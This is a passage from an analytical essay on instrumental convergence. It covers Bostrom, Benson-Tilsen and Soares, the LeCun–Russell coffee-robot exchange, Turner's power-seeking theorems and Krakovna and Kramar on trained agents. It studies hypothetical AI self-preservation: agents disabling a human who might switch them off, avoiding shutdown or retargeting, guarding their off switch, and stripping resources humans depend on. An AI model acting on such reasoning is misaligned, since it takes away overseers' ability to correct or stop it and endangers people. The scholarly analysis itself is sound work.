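The second half also varies in strength within the paper. The formal statement refers to "many" intelligent agents, but the sentence that introduces it refers to "almost any" intelligent agent. If a tenth of all intelligent agents sought extra resources, that might well count as many, but not as almost all. Later summaries tend to use the stronger version and treat usefulness as sufficient reason for it. *Why We Need Friendly AI* predicts that advanced AIs will have goals such as acquiring resources because these are useful for almost any set of final goals. An explanatory post published by IEET, a technology think tank, likewise calls usefulness the "simple reason"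 why a superintelligent AI is likely to have certain sub-goals. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as Gallow quotes it, Bostrom contends that convergence gives us reason to think existential catastrophe is "the default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. That is a version of the strong thesis, and it needs premises about degree and about people's ability to respond.

### Bostrom's limits on the resource claim

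Bostrom is more careful when he discusses particular means. He thinks an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom says that a resource's value to an agent depends on what the agent can make from it, and so on the available technology. Agents that can't acquire resources easily, or can't turn raw matter into anything useful, may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. The same may be true of agents competing with others of similar power. A latecomer may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. He adds that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence should reason if it is unsure whether others like it exist, and that this may be an important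 qualification to his examples.

Bostrom's strongest claims are about a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no significant rivals. With mature technology, such an agent would need to build only one self-reproducing space probe to gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant matter to build computers that plan the use of the planet, and defences to protect it. An addition that helped very little could still be worth making, because it would take so few of the agent's resources.

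One might expect an impatient singleton to stop expanding eventually, because resources that arrive in a hundred million years are worth almost nothing to it today. Bostrom replies that the cost of a probe launched at that time is also worth almost nothing today. Suppose that launching a probe costs $c$ and brings in resources worth $r$, both valued at the time of launch, and that the agent multiplies anything $t$ years away by $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is slightly less than 1. The launch is then worth

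$$\delta^t (r - c)$$

today, which is positive whenever $r$ is greater than $c$, however large $t$ is. So impatience alone doesn't stop the expansion. But the agent still needs $r$ to be greater than $c$, which is the worth-the-cost claim again.

Bostrom also considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to keep checking indefinitely that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, even though the task seems to need only a little wire. He says the agent would continue as long as no alternative action had higher expected utility.

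Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure it has succeeded, and each round of checking and repair removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first round raises its chance of success by 0.0009 and the second by 0.00009. Because the agent cares only about paperclips, time and effort don't matter to it unless they affect the paperclips. In that respect, Bostrom's example is better than it first appears. But if collecting materials for each round carries a 1 in 10,000 risk that somebody retaliates by destroying the paperclips, the agent should do one round and stop, because the second would add less than it risks. A singleton might face no such risk, but an agent surrounded by people able to destroy the paperclips probably would.

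Bostrom warns that an agent with convergent reasons may still be hard to predict, because it might pursue resources in ways that never occur to us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point with chess. You can't predict the next move of a program that plays far better than you do, but you can predict that it will win. That prediction can help you decide whether to play the program for money, but not how to defend against its next move.

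### An agent indifferent to one region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to turn these arguments into a theorem. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every step, the agent chooses an action in each region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state.

The agent also has resources, which it divides among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it has allocated there, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. A resource is anything that makes further actions available, so a technique for smelting iron counts as well as the iron.

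The agent's utility depends only on the final state of the universe, and is the sum of a separate amount for each region:

$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n).$$

The agent follows whichever feasible plan leads to the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region contributes the same amount to that total whatever its state.

Suppose the agent wants as many crates as possible in a warehouse and is indifferent to a nearby meadow with trees. The paper calls a course of action in the meadow a "cheap lunch" if every step gives back all the resources it used and at least one step produces something new. Cutting timber qualifies if the agent gets its saw back undamaged. The lunch must also be compatible with the agent's plan for the warehouse, so the agent can use the saw in the meadow only when that plan doesn't need it.

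Their first theorem is that if a cheap lunch in the meadow is compatible with some optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan includes taking resources from the meadow. Leaving the meadow alone may be just as good. The second theorem gives a condition that rules out such a tie. Let $u$ be the best result the agent can achieve outside the meadow without taking anything from it, and let $v$ be the result it can achieve with the timber. If $v$ is greater than $u$, then every optimal plan takes something from the meadow, because the meadow contributes the same constant $k$ in either case and $v + k$ is greater than $u + k$.

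The third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the meadow. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference that the meadow's state could make to the agent's utility. If $v$ is greater than $u + \Delta$, every optimal plan still takes something. For example, if the agent can fill 10 crates without the timber and 13 with it, it will cut timber even if the meadow matters as much to it as 2 crates. If the meadow matters as much as 5 crates, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may or may not cut timber.

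An agent that "takes something" from a region might take only a single branch. A toy example, the Bit Universe, illustrates the stronger idea that the agent strips the region. Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

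Suppose the region the agent doesn't care about has three unburned cells, and the other regions contain four 0s and two 1s, all of which matter equally. If the agent leaves the first region alone, it can get at most four 1s, by burning two of the 0s and flipping the other two. If it burns the three cells in the first region, it can flip three 0s and get five 1s. In general, if there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all the cells in the neglected region, or all but one. An agent that does care about the region still doesn't leave it alone, but sets as many cells as it can to 1 or burns them for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that we think of humans as living in this region.

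The theorems are valid, so any objection has to be to their assumptions. The most important assumption is that the agent loses nothing that matters by taking the resources. The definition of a cheap lunch requires each step to give back whatever it used. The paper's example of solar panels, which take energy to build and return it later, fits only if building the panels and recovering the energy count as one step. The agent also acts in every region at once, so work in the meadow takes no time away from the warehouse. Delay does no harm because only the final state counts. If the agent had to choose between sawing and packing, or if it wanted its crates by noon, the second theorem might not apply.

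The result also requires that extra resources make a better outcome possible elsewhere, which isn't the case if the warehouse holds only 10 crates. It requires that nobody in the meadow fights back. According to the paper, the model can handle other agents only if we assume that the main agent has some general way to predict what they will do. The result also requires an agent that always finds the best plan, and the authors acknowledge that the model may have little bearing on which strategies a more limited algorithm would discover.

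In terms of the four claims, the theorems show that a worth-the-cost claim follows analytically from a usefulness claim and the assumption that costs are negligible. The derivation is valuable because anyone who rejects the conclusion now has to say which assumption they reject.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model in this way against the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. In the model, abundance elsewhere isn't enough, because the agent can take those resources and ours as well. Tipler would need to show that a machine would lose more than it gained by stripping the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible, given that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and has an average of about 100 million joules of chemical energy stored in plants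 and other living things. These figures are empirical, so they could support a claim about the real world that the theorem can't. But they measure only what the machine would gain, and its losses would depend on how strongly people resisted and on what else it could do with the same equipment.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat trade in the same way. Others had argued that intelligent machines would cooperate with people because cooperation is also useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this reasonable as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But an agent that could gain more by force would use it, unless its goals gave it a reason not to.

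### The robot and the coffee

On 26 September 2019, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in the often violent primates from which humans descend, they wrote, but AI systems never had to evolve a survival instinct. They cited orangutans, which are intelligent but largely solitary, and suggested that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

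This argument is about final goals. Omohundro and Bostrom would agree that a machine need not value survival or power for its own sake. When LeCun posted the article online, a commenter said that the worry was about instrumental goals, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave an example that he called trivial to construct.

Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and may collect rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off first, and the agent can press a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the optimal solution necessarily includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no built-in hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He thought this could not be disputed because it was just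 mathematics.

Let the coffee be worth 1 and let $p$ be the chance that the human switches the robot off on the way. If the robot goes straight for the coffee, its expected reward is $1 - p$. If it presses the button first, its expected reward is 1, which is larger whenever $p$ is above zero.

But "however small" is correct only if pressing the button has no downside. In many such models, a reward loses a little of its value with each step of delay. If it loses 1% per step and pressing the button takes one step, the robot compares 0.99 with $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that it is switched off. It presses the button if $p$ is above 1%, but if $p$ is 0.5%, it ignores the human and gets the coffee.

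LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them such objectives without safeguards. He had several reasons:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and you can turn it off.
- Competent designers would put safeguards into the objective, as car makers fit brakes. They would also include a way of adding new terms when the machine did something bad that nobody had foreseen. Societies already correct people's behaviour through education and law, and machines should be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly.
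- Even a superintelligent machine has a body that people can attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
- A second machine, designed only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.
- The AI systems of the time learned from an objective in advance and then carried out their tasks without referring to it. Nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world, so the debate was premature.
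- Instrumental subgoals influence behaviour much less than built-in objectives do. Otherwise, LeCun asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate each other?

Most of these points concern the relevance of Russell's mathematics, not its correctness. The point about safeguards is strong within Russell's own model. If the robot also receives a penalty of $d$ for pressing the button, it will press only when $p$ is greater than $d$, so a large enough penalty solves the problem. But designers have to foresee the button to set that penalty. Zador suggested that a robot able to do anything wouldn't kill anyone, because it could protect itself in endless other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could ever switch off. A penalty for harming people would not prevent a robot from building the force field.

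Correcting the objective later is a good safeguard if the machine lets people do it. But replacing the robot's coffee goal threatens the coffee as much as switching the robot off does. A robot that understood this, and could easily prevent either one, would have the same reason to do so in both cases. Engineers can easily change the objectives of today's machines, but that doesn't settle what would happen with such a robot.

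Both men cited Facebook's software. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, since the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun thought the story was unremarkable, because bad side effects had appeared and the company had dealt with them. The case is good evidence that capable organisations sometimes choose bad objectives and sometimes fix them. We can learn little from it about machines that resist correction, since LeCun said that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Researchers have since tested how AI agents respond to the prospect of shutdown.

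LeCun's remark that the robot has no reason to survive after delivering the coffee seems right for most errands. The robot could keep checking that the coffee had arrived, like the agent with its 32 paperclips, but only if checking carried no risk and it had nothing better to do. The orangutans are weaker evidence, because dominating others may not be worth much to an animal that lives alone. If so, they don't show that agents neglect means that are worth having. An instrumental goal's influence on an agent should depend on how much the goal helps. In Russell's model, the robot has far more reason to press the button when $p$ is one half than when it is one in a thousand.

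### What an easy example can prove

Russell's example proves that an agent can have reason to disable a person without any built-in wish to survive or dominate. This refutes the view that such a wish is necessary. The example uses a small model that is easy to build, but even a very simple counterexample can refute a claim that many people believe.

Nothing in the calculation depends on coffee. The same inequality holds for any goal that the robot can achieve only by staying switched on, as long as pressing the button carries no penalty and nothing in the goal counts against it. But the calculation holds the environment fixed, and Zador's main objection was about the environment. He said that in a world with other people, killing somebody carries a considerable risk of retaliation, and there are usually other ways to get the coffee. Russell replied that switching off the human was optimal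 in the model as he had defined it, and both were right because Zador was describing a different model.

The example can't show how likely such behaviour is, which depends on what objectives people will give to capable machines, what those machines will be able to do, and how often disabling a person would be their best option. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, trying to summarise the exchange as it went along, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of matching machines' objectives to human values, while Russell would not take that risk with human survival. If so, part of the disagreement was about how much risk is acceptable, which no version of the instrumental convergence thesis could settle.

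*Review of debate on instrumental convergence* argues that hardly anyone changed their mind, and that the participants never realised they should have been debating a question about probability. Given a task environment and their beliefs about what objective the agent might have, they should have asked how probable it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that an AI system would learn to do it. The question about optimality requires a measure over goals, and in the same year researchers began to prove theorems about what is optimal for most reward functions.

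## The power-seeking theorems, 2019 to 2023

Russell's coffee robot has a single reward function, so his calculation can't show how common the robot's incentive would be. Alexander Turner and four co-authors kept the environment fixed and varied the reward function. They asked which actions would be optimal for most reward functions an agent in that environment could have. Their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, went online in 2019 and appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

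Turner's team left out the resources that Benson-Tilsen and Soares had built into their model. Agents in the team's model have only states to visit and a reward for each state, so anything that counts as power has to come from how the states connect.

### A fork with three endings

The environments in the paper are Markov decision processes, like Russell's example. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent always knows which state it is in. In Pac-Man, for example, a state is everything on the screen at one moment.

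A reward function gives each state a reward, a number the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The agent multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent cares about little beyond the next step when $\gamma$ is near 0 and becomes very patient as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total of these discounted rewards, which is the optimal value of the starting state $s$ for the reward function $R$, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$.

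A small environment illustrates most of the theory. An agent stands at a fork. The left road leads to A, and the right road leads to a junction where the agent can choose B or C. Once it reaches A, B or C, it stays there for good and collects that state's reward at every step. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post in which Turner explains the paper, uses this layout with candy on one side and a chocolate bar or a hug on the other.

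A patient agent chooses almost entirely by where it will end up, so it goes left if A has the highest reward of the three, and right if B or C does.

### Power as average success

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* adopts a philosophical view on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an ideal agent can do by one reward function. Averaging it over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions measures how well the agent can do in general. The paper calls the result POWER, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word:

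$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can no longer affect that reward. The total of future rewards tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the fraction in front turns it into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. At A, the agent has no choices left and gets 1/2 per step on average. At the junction, it can get the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3. At the fork, a patient agent can get the largest of three, which averages 3/4. (The largest of $n$ draws averages $n/(n+1)$.) These averages are the POWER of the three states.

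An impatient agent has less POWER at the fork. If it cares only about the next step, it can choose between A and the junction, so it gets the larger of two draws instead of the largest of three. In Turner's example, two roommates agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will decide where they live next year. The first has more POWER if $\gamma$ is near 0, and the second has more if $\gamma$ is near 1.

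Agents usually give up POWER to get what they want. If the agent goes right and then picks B, its POWER falls from 2/3 at the junction to 1/2 at B. Turner compares agents to consumers, who earn money so that they can spend it. So preferring the right-hand road does not mean preferring to gather POWER indefinitely, which is closer to what the strong thesis needs.

By definition, an agent that starts from a state with more POWER can do better on average, with the average weighted by $\mathcal{D}$. This is Hobbes's move again, with "some future apparent good" replaced by an average over many goods. But the definition doesn't settle which states have more POWER, or whether going to them is optimal for most reward functions.

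"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" denies that optimal policies "tautologically" tend to seek POWER, and proves it with a counterexample. In one environment, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north-east is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, and going north for only one-third.

A simple map can produce these figures. Suppose a patient traveller can go to a harbour town or take a direct road to a crossroads that leads to two villages. From the harbour, the traveller can either settle there or go on to the crossroads. The harbour has more POWER than the crossroads because it gives access to three places instead of two. But going there is a detour unless the harbour is the best of the three, which is true for one goal in three. POWER is an average over many goals, while each traveller has only one and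 already knows what it is. A traveller who won't settle in the harbour gains nothing from having that option, and going that way takes a little longer.

### Swapping rewards

So the theorems need conditions. We can see how they work at the fork by giving A, B and C the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in every possible order.

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Better road for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|
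| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

Four of the six permutations favour the right-hand road. The general proof pairs reward functions instead of listing cases. If left is strictly better under a reward function, swapping the rewards of A and B gives B the highest reward, so right becomes strictly better. Two different reward functions are still different after the swap, since swapping again restores the originals. So every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and the left-favouring functions can't outnumber the right-favouring ones. At the fork, swapping A and C gives each left-favouring function a second partner.

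The paper calls all the rearrangements of a reward function its orbit, and uses orbits to define "most". An action is better than an alternative for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the action as strictly favour the alternative. It compares this to a vote that the action can't lose.

The definition avoids the problem that "most" has no definite meaning for an infinite collection. There are infinitely many orbits, but each one is finite, because a finite number of states can be rearranged in only finitely many ways. Since no orbit has a majority against the claim, nobody has to decide how much weight to give each orbit.

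However, "most" is weaker here than in ordinary English, because a tie is enough. If the rewards are 3, 3 and 1, one of the three distinct rearrangements favours right and the other two leave the agent indifferent. If all three rewards are equal, no rearrangement favours either side. The paper adds a condition that prevents ties in at least one orbit. If the larger set has an extra option that is the only best one for some reward function, the reverse claim is false, so in at least one orbit more rearrangements favour the larger set than the smaller one.

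Every member of an orbit also counts equally. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote, and grants that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Equal counting is harmless if rearranging the rewards among the states leaves our probability distribution unchanged, as when every reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The theorem then directly implies that right is at least as likely as left to be optimal. An early version of the paper assumed this kind of independence. The published theorem holds for any distribution, but only as a statement about orbits.

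### Which environments have the symmetry

The paper proves two main kinds of result about what is optimal. One holds at every discount rate, but only if the futures on one side contain an exact step-by-step copy of the futures on the other. The fork doesn't meet this condition, because the agent reaches A after one step and B after two.

The timing does matter there. With independent rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, going left is worth $r_A$ per step, and going right is worth $(1-\gamma)\,r_J + \gamma \max(r_B, r_C)$, where $r_J$ is the reward at the junction. Since $r_A$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is below any given number in that range is the number itself. So the share of goals that favour right is the average value of going right:

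$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12 + \gamma\cdot\tfrac23 = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\gamma}{6}.$$

An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer either road. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the right-hand road is better for 65% of goals, and the share approaches two-thirds as the agent becomes more patient.

The other kind of result covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so the result compares only the places, or repeating cycles of places, where an agent can end up. Its condition is much easier to satisfy, and the fork satisfies it.

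The result applies to shutdown, which modellers often represent as a single state that nobody can leave. If there are at least two other states where the agent could stay, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than the shutdown state. In Pac-Man, a ghost sends the player to one "game over" screen, while survival leaves open thousands of different cycles. Turner's post also describes a position in noughts and crosses where all but one of the available moves end the game at once, and the remaining move allows five further endings. With independent rewards, that move is optimal for half of all goals, and each of the others is optimal for a tenth.

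The same theorem covers behaviour nobody would find alarming, because the mathematics is the same for shutdown as for any other dead end. It implies that a robot tends not to sit in the exact centre of a room for ever, since that is also a single state among many. The related result for all discount rates suggests that a robot in a room with a vase tends not to smash the vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves it fewer options.

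Which actions keep more options open also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If Pac-Man's "game over" screen came in ten thousand colours and the player could choose between them, dying would keep plenty of options open. Whether those options should count depends on whether agents are likely to care about the colour, which can't be determined from the layout of the states. Thorstad bases one of his objections to the theorems on this dependence.

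### What the count leaves out

Now suppose that taking the right-hand road costs $c$, measured in the same units as the rewards. A patient agent goes right only if the better of B and C exceeds A by more than $c$. Let $m$ be the better of B and C. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, its probability density is $2m$, and the chance that A is below $m - c$ is $m - c$ itself, as long as $m$ is greater than $c$. The share of goals that favour right is therefore

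$$\int_c^1 2m\,(m-c)\,dm \;=\; \frac{2}{3} - c + \frac{c^3}{3}.$$

The share is about 0.57 at a cost of 0.1 and about 0.47 at a cost of 0.2. It falls to one half at a cost of roughly 0.17.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof no longer applies. Let the rewards at A, B and C be 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and let the penalty for taking the right-hand road be 0.2. Left is better, 0.7 to 0.4. If we swap the rewards at A and B, left is still better, 0.6 to 0.5, because the penalty stays on the right-hand road. In the paper's model, a penalty would have to be a low reward at some state, and a permutation would move it along with the other rewards. The symmetry assumption therefore serves much the same purpose as the cheap lunch in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem. It excludes environments in which the road to more options reliably carries the larger penalty.

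The measure over goals can matter more than the cost. Suppose that 90% of the weight is on goals that rank A first, perhaps because A is the finished job and developers reward agents for finishing it. Then, without any cost, 10% of the weight is on goals that favour right. The permutation count is still four out of six, because it ignores the weights.

| Assumptions | Share of goals favouring the right-hand road |
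|---|---|
| Patient agent, independent and evenly spread rewards, no cost | 0.67 |
| The same, but with ten endings on the right instead of two | 0.91 |
| The same as the first row, but the agent cares only about the next step | 0.50 |
| The same as the first row, but going right costs 0.2 | 0.47 |
| The same as the first row, but 90% of the weight is on goals that rank A first | 0.10 |

Each share follows from its assumptions by arithmetic, so each row is analytic. Which row is closest to the situation of, say, a warehouse robot is an empirical question that no theorem can answer. Turner's post gives the example of driving to the nearest airport, which is a good first step towards most places on Earth, but not for somebody whose private jet can take off from anywhere. That person could have the same goals as an ordinary traveller and differ only in their environment.

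The theorems go further than the usefulness claim in one respect, which is that they concern optimal actions. An optimal action beats every alternative once the agent has counted all the rewards and delays, so it is worth taking, not just useful. But the theorems depend on a list of assumptions that a real environment may not meet. Tarsney makes the general point that results resting on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to convergence in Bostrom's sense, which was supposed to hold across a wide range of both.

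"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021) acknowledges that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. It offers only a conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and it has no formal account of when agents that seek POWER would disempower anyone else. It also points out that designers try to specify good reward functions, so nobody should treat a designed reward function as an arbitrary member of its orbit. It replies that specifying a member that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking may still be hard. That is plausible, but it is a claim about the difficulty of engineering, and the symmetry argument doesn't independently support it.

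### What a limited agent can find

Optimal policies are a poor guide to agents that can't find them. For example, under some policy, you would buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery.

The paper's appendix illustrates the problem with an environment that has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. Half of them lead left, where two endings are easy to reach. The other half lead right, where one action leads to a third ending, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. An ideal agent has more POWER on the right because it can choose among three endings. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find either of the two special actions. For that agent, going right leads to only one ending, so it has more choice on the left.

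The authors therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the policies that an agent can find. If rewards are uniformly distributed, a patient agent at the start scores 1/2 if it knows nothing, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy endings, and 5/6 if it can reach all five. So two agents in the same place, with the same possible goals, may have instrumental reasons to go in opposite directions because one of them knows more. That fits Bostrom's remark that a resource's value depends on the available technology. It also makes it harder to work out from a map of a real system's surroundings what that system would gain.

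### Agents that don't optimise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument doesn't require agents to be optimal. A decision procedure takes in some setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it chooses from the first set, some rearrangement of the setting makes it choose from the second.

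Their example is a Pac-Man player whose game can end in death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. If the utilities are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, a maximiser chooses death. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's makes it choose the cherry, and swapping death's with the apple's makes it choose the apple. The general theorem is that if there are $n$ such rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first. This also answered the earlier paper's open question of whether more options mean a stronger tendency. If one road's options contain 500 copies of the other's, that road is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

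The proof works for a long list of procedures:

- A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses at random, but gives exponentially more weight to outcomes with higher utility. With the utilities above, and a standard amount of randomness, it survives with a probability of 0.007. If the cherry is worth 10 and death 5, it survives with a probability of 0.993.
- A satisficer chooses at random among outcomes that are good enough. If "good enough" means a utility of at least 3, two of the three outcomes always qualify. In two of the six permutations, both of them are fruit and the agent certainly survives. In the other four, the choice is between death and one fruit, and each has a probability of one half.
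- An agent that minimises utility also survives in four of the six permutations, because the worst outcome is a fruit more often than it is death.
- An agent that ignores utility and picks an ending at random survives two-thirds of the time whatever the setting.

By contrast, an agent that always chooses death isn't retargetable, because no setting changes its choice.

Critics often complained that the first paper's model assumed perfect rationality. This list is evidence that the tendency doesn't depend on that assumption. But it also shows how little "seek" means in the theorem. The random agent isn't trying to survive or to achieve anything else. It tends to end up in the larger set only because of that set's size, just as a dart thrown blindly at a world map probably lands in an ocean. A pursuit claim is about agents that try to get something. The theorem applies to such agents too, but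 it doesn't distinguish them from agents that choose at random.

The prediction also depends on what the setting assigns values to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player dies unless it goes down. If the setting gives a value to each *action*, there are four alternatives to going down, so at least four times as many settings favour one of them as favour going down, and most settings lead to death. If the setting gives a value to each *later screen*, most of the valuable screens require the player to be alive, so the player tends to go down. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over final outcomes as more useful and more worrying. They are probably right that people want machines they can direct towards outcomes, but the theorem needs this as an additional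 premise.

They use the same game to connect retargetability with ability. Suppose a training algorithm rewards the player for the items it holds at the end, with a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away. If the key is worth more, the player stays in the first room. Swapping the two values should make the player go and get the sword, but only if the algorithm explores well enough to find it. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't redirect it. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, is much better at exploring and is probably retargetable in this way. They speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore produce agents that tend to seek power in the real world. This extrapolates from video games to the real world, as they largely acknowledge.

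### Goals that fit the training data

Developers choose the reward function they train an agent on, and that training would rule out many of the possible reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether most of the goals that training leaves open would still lead an agent to avoid shutdown.

They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. One of their examples is CoinRun, a game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end fit the agent's training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

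The proof places the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can either shut down or carry on. Because training never visited the states ahead, rearranging their rewards doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data, so the permutation argument can be applied entirely to those states.

The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. Suppose the shutdown state is worth 6, a charging dock is worth 4, and repeated visits to the dock are worth 1.2 visits after discounting. Shutting down earns 6 and the dock earns 4.8, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down earns 4 and the dock earns 7.2, so the agent carries on. With $n$ states like the dock, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that favour avoiding it, one for each possible swap.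 At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals with a strict preference therefore favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training, and that this goal is drawn at random from the set of goals compatible with training. They also assume that the states and actions are finite in number, rewards are never negative, the agent is patient enough, and no training state is reachable.

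The requirement that rewards are never negative matters because engineers often subtract a point for each step a robot spends on a task, so that it finishes quickly. If every state ahead of the agent had a negative reward, each return to the dock would add to its losses, and shutting down early could be its best option.

The assumption of a random pick is harder to defend. In the proof, each new state has its own reward, which can take any value whatever the agent learned elsewhere. But CoinRun suggests that learned goals carry over. The agent that ran past the coin had learned in training to go to the end of the level, and it did the same in a level it had never seen. A typical random pick from the set would be a goal such as "reach the coin in the old levels, and stand next to the third crate in this one". An agent that generalises from features of its old surroundings is unlikely to learn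 such a goal, however many of them there are. The result does establish that good behaviour in training doesn't *logically* exclude goals that favour avoiding shutdown, and that such goals are in the majority if we count each new state's reward as independent of everything else. It doesn't settle how training selects among the goals that fit, and researchers disagree about that.

### Turner's verdict on his own work

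On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his explanatory post, calling the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do, and expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who did not already know better.

Turner objects to treating the reward function as the trained network's goal. In the theorems, the agent maximises the reward function. But he argues that when companies train neural networks, the reward mostly controls how strongly the training algorithm adjusts the network after each piece of behaviour. If developers reward a network for winning at chess, the habits that came before its wins grow stronger. Those habits determine whether the finished network has the goal of winning, the goal of getting a high reward number, or no goal at all. So we can't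 infer what the network will do from a theorem about what would maximise the reward function.

Turner went further in his 2024 memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, writing that the confusion between reward and goals had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", since he had written two papers of them. The second is his paper with Tadepalli, which he had still recommended in his 2023 note as treating reward functions more realistically.

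The permutation argument is still valid, and it applies to anything that chooses between outcomes according to an adjustable set of values, whether or not those values came from a reward function. If a trained network has goals of its own, the theorems can apply to those goals, which is how Krakovna and Kramar use them. Turner gave up the assumptions that we can infer a network's goals from its reward function and that counting the possible goals shows which ones training will produce.

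His memo also covers only language models that receive ordinary training followed by a light round of reinforcement learning. It explicitly excludes cases where developers deliberately train a system to be an autonomous agent. A commenter asked about training capable systems for a very long time on tasks that reward outcomes, until they learn to pursue specific results in all kinds of circumstances. The reply was that this could be a very bad idea, because "you train for agency, you might well get agency", but that it still wasn't obvious it would lead to disaster by default.

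## Doubts that power and resources help most goals, from 2023

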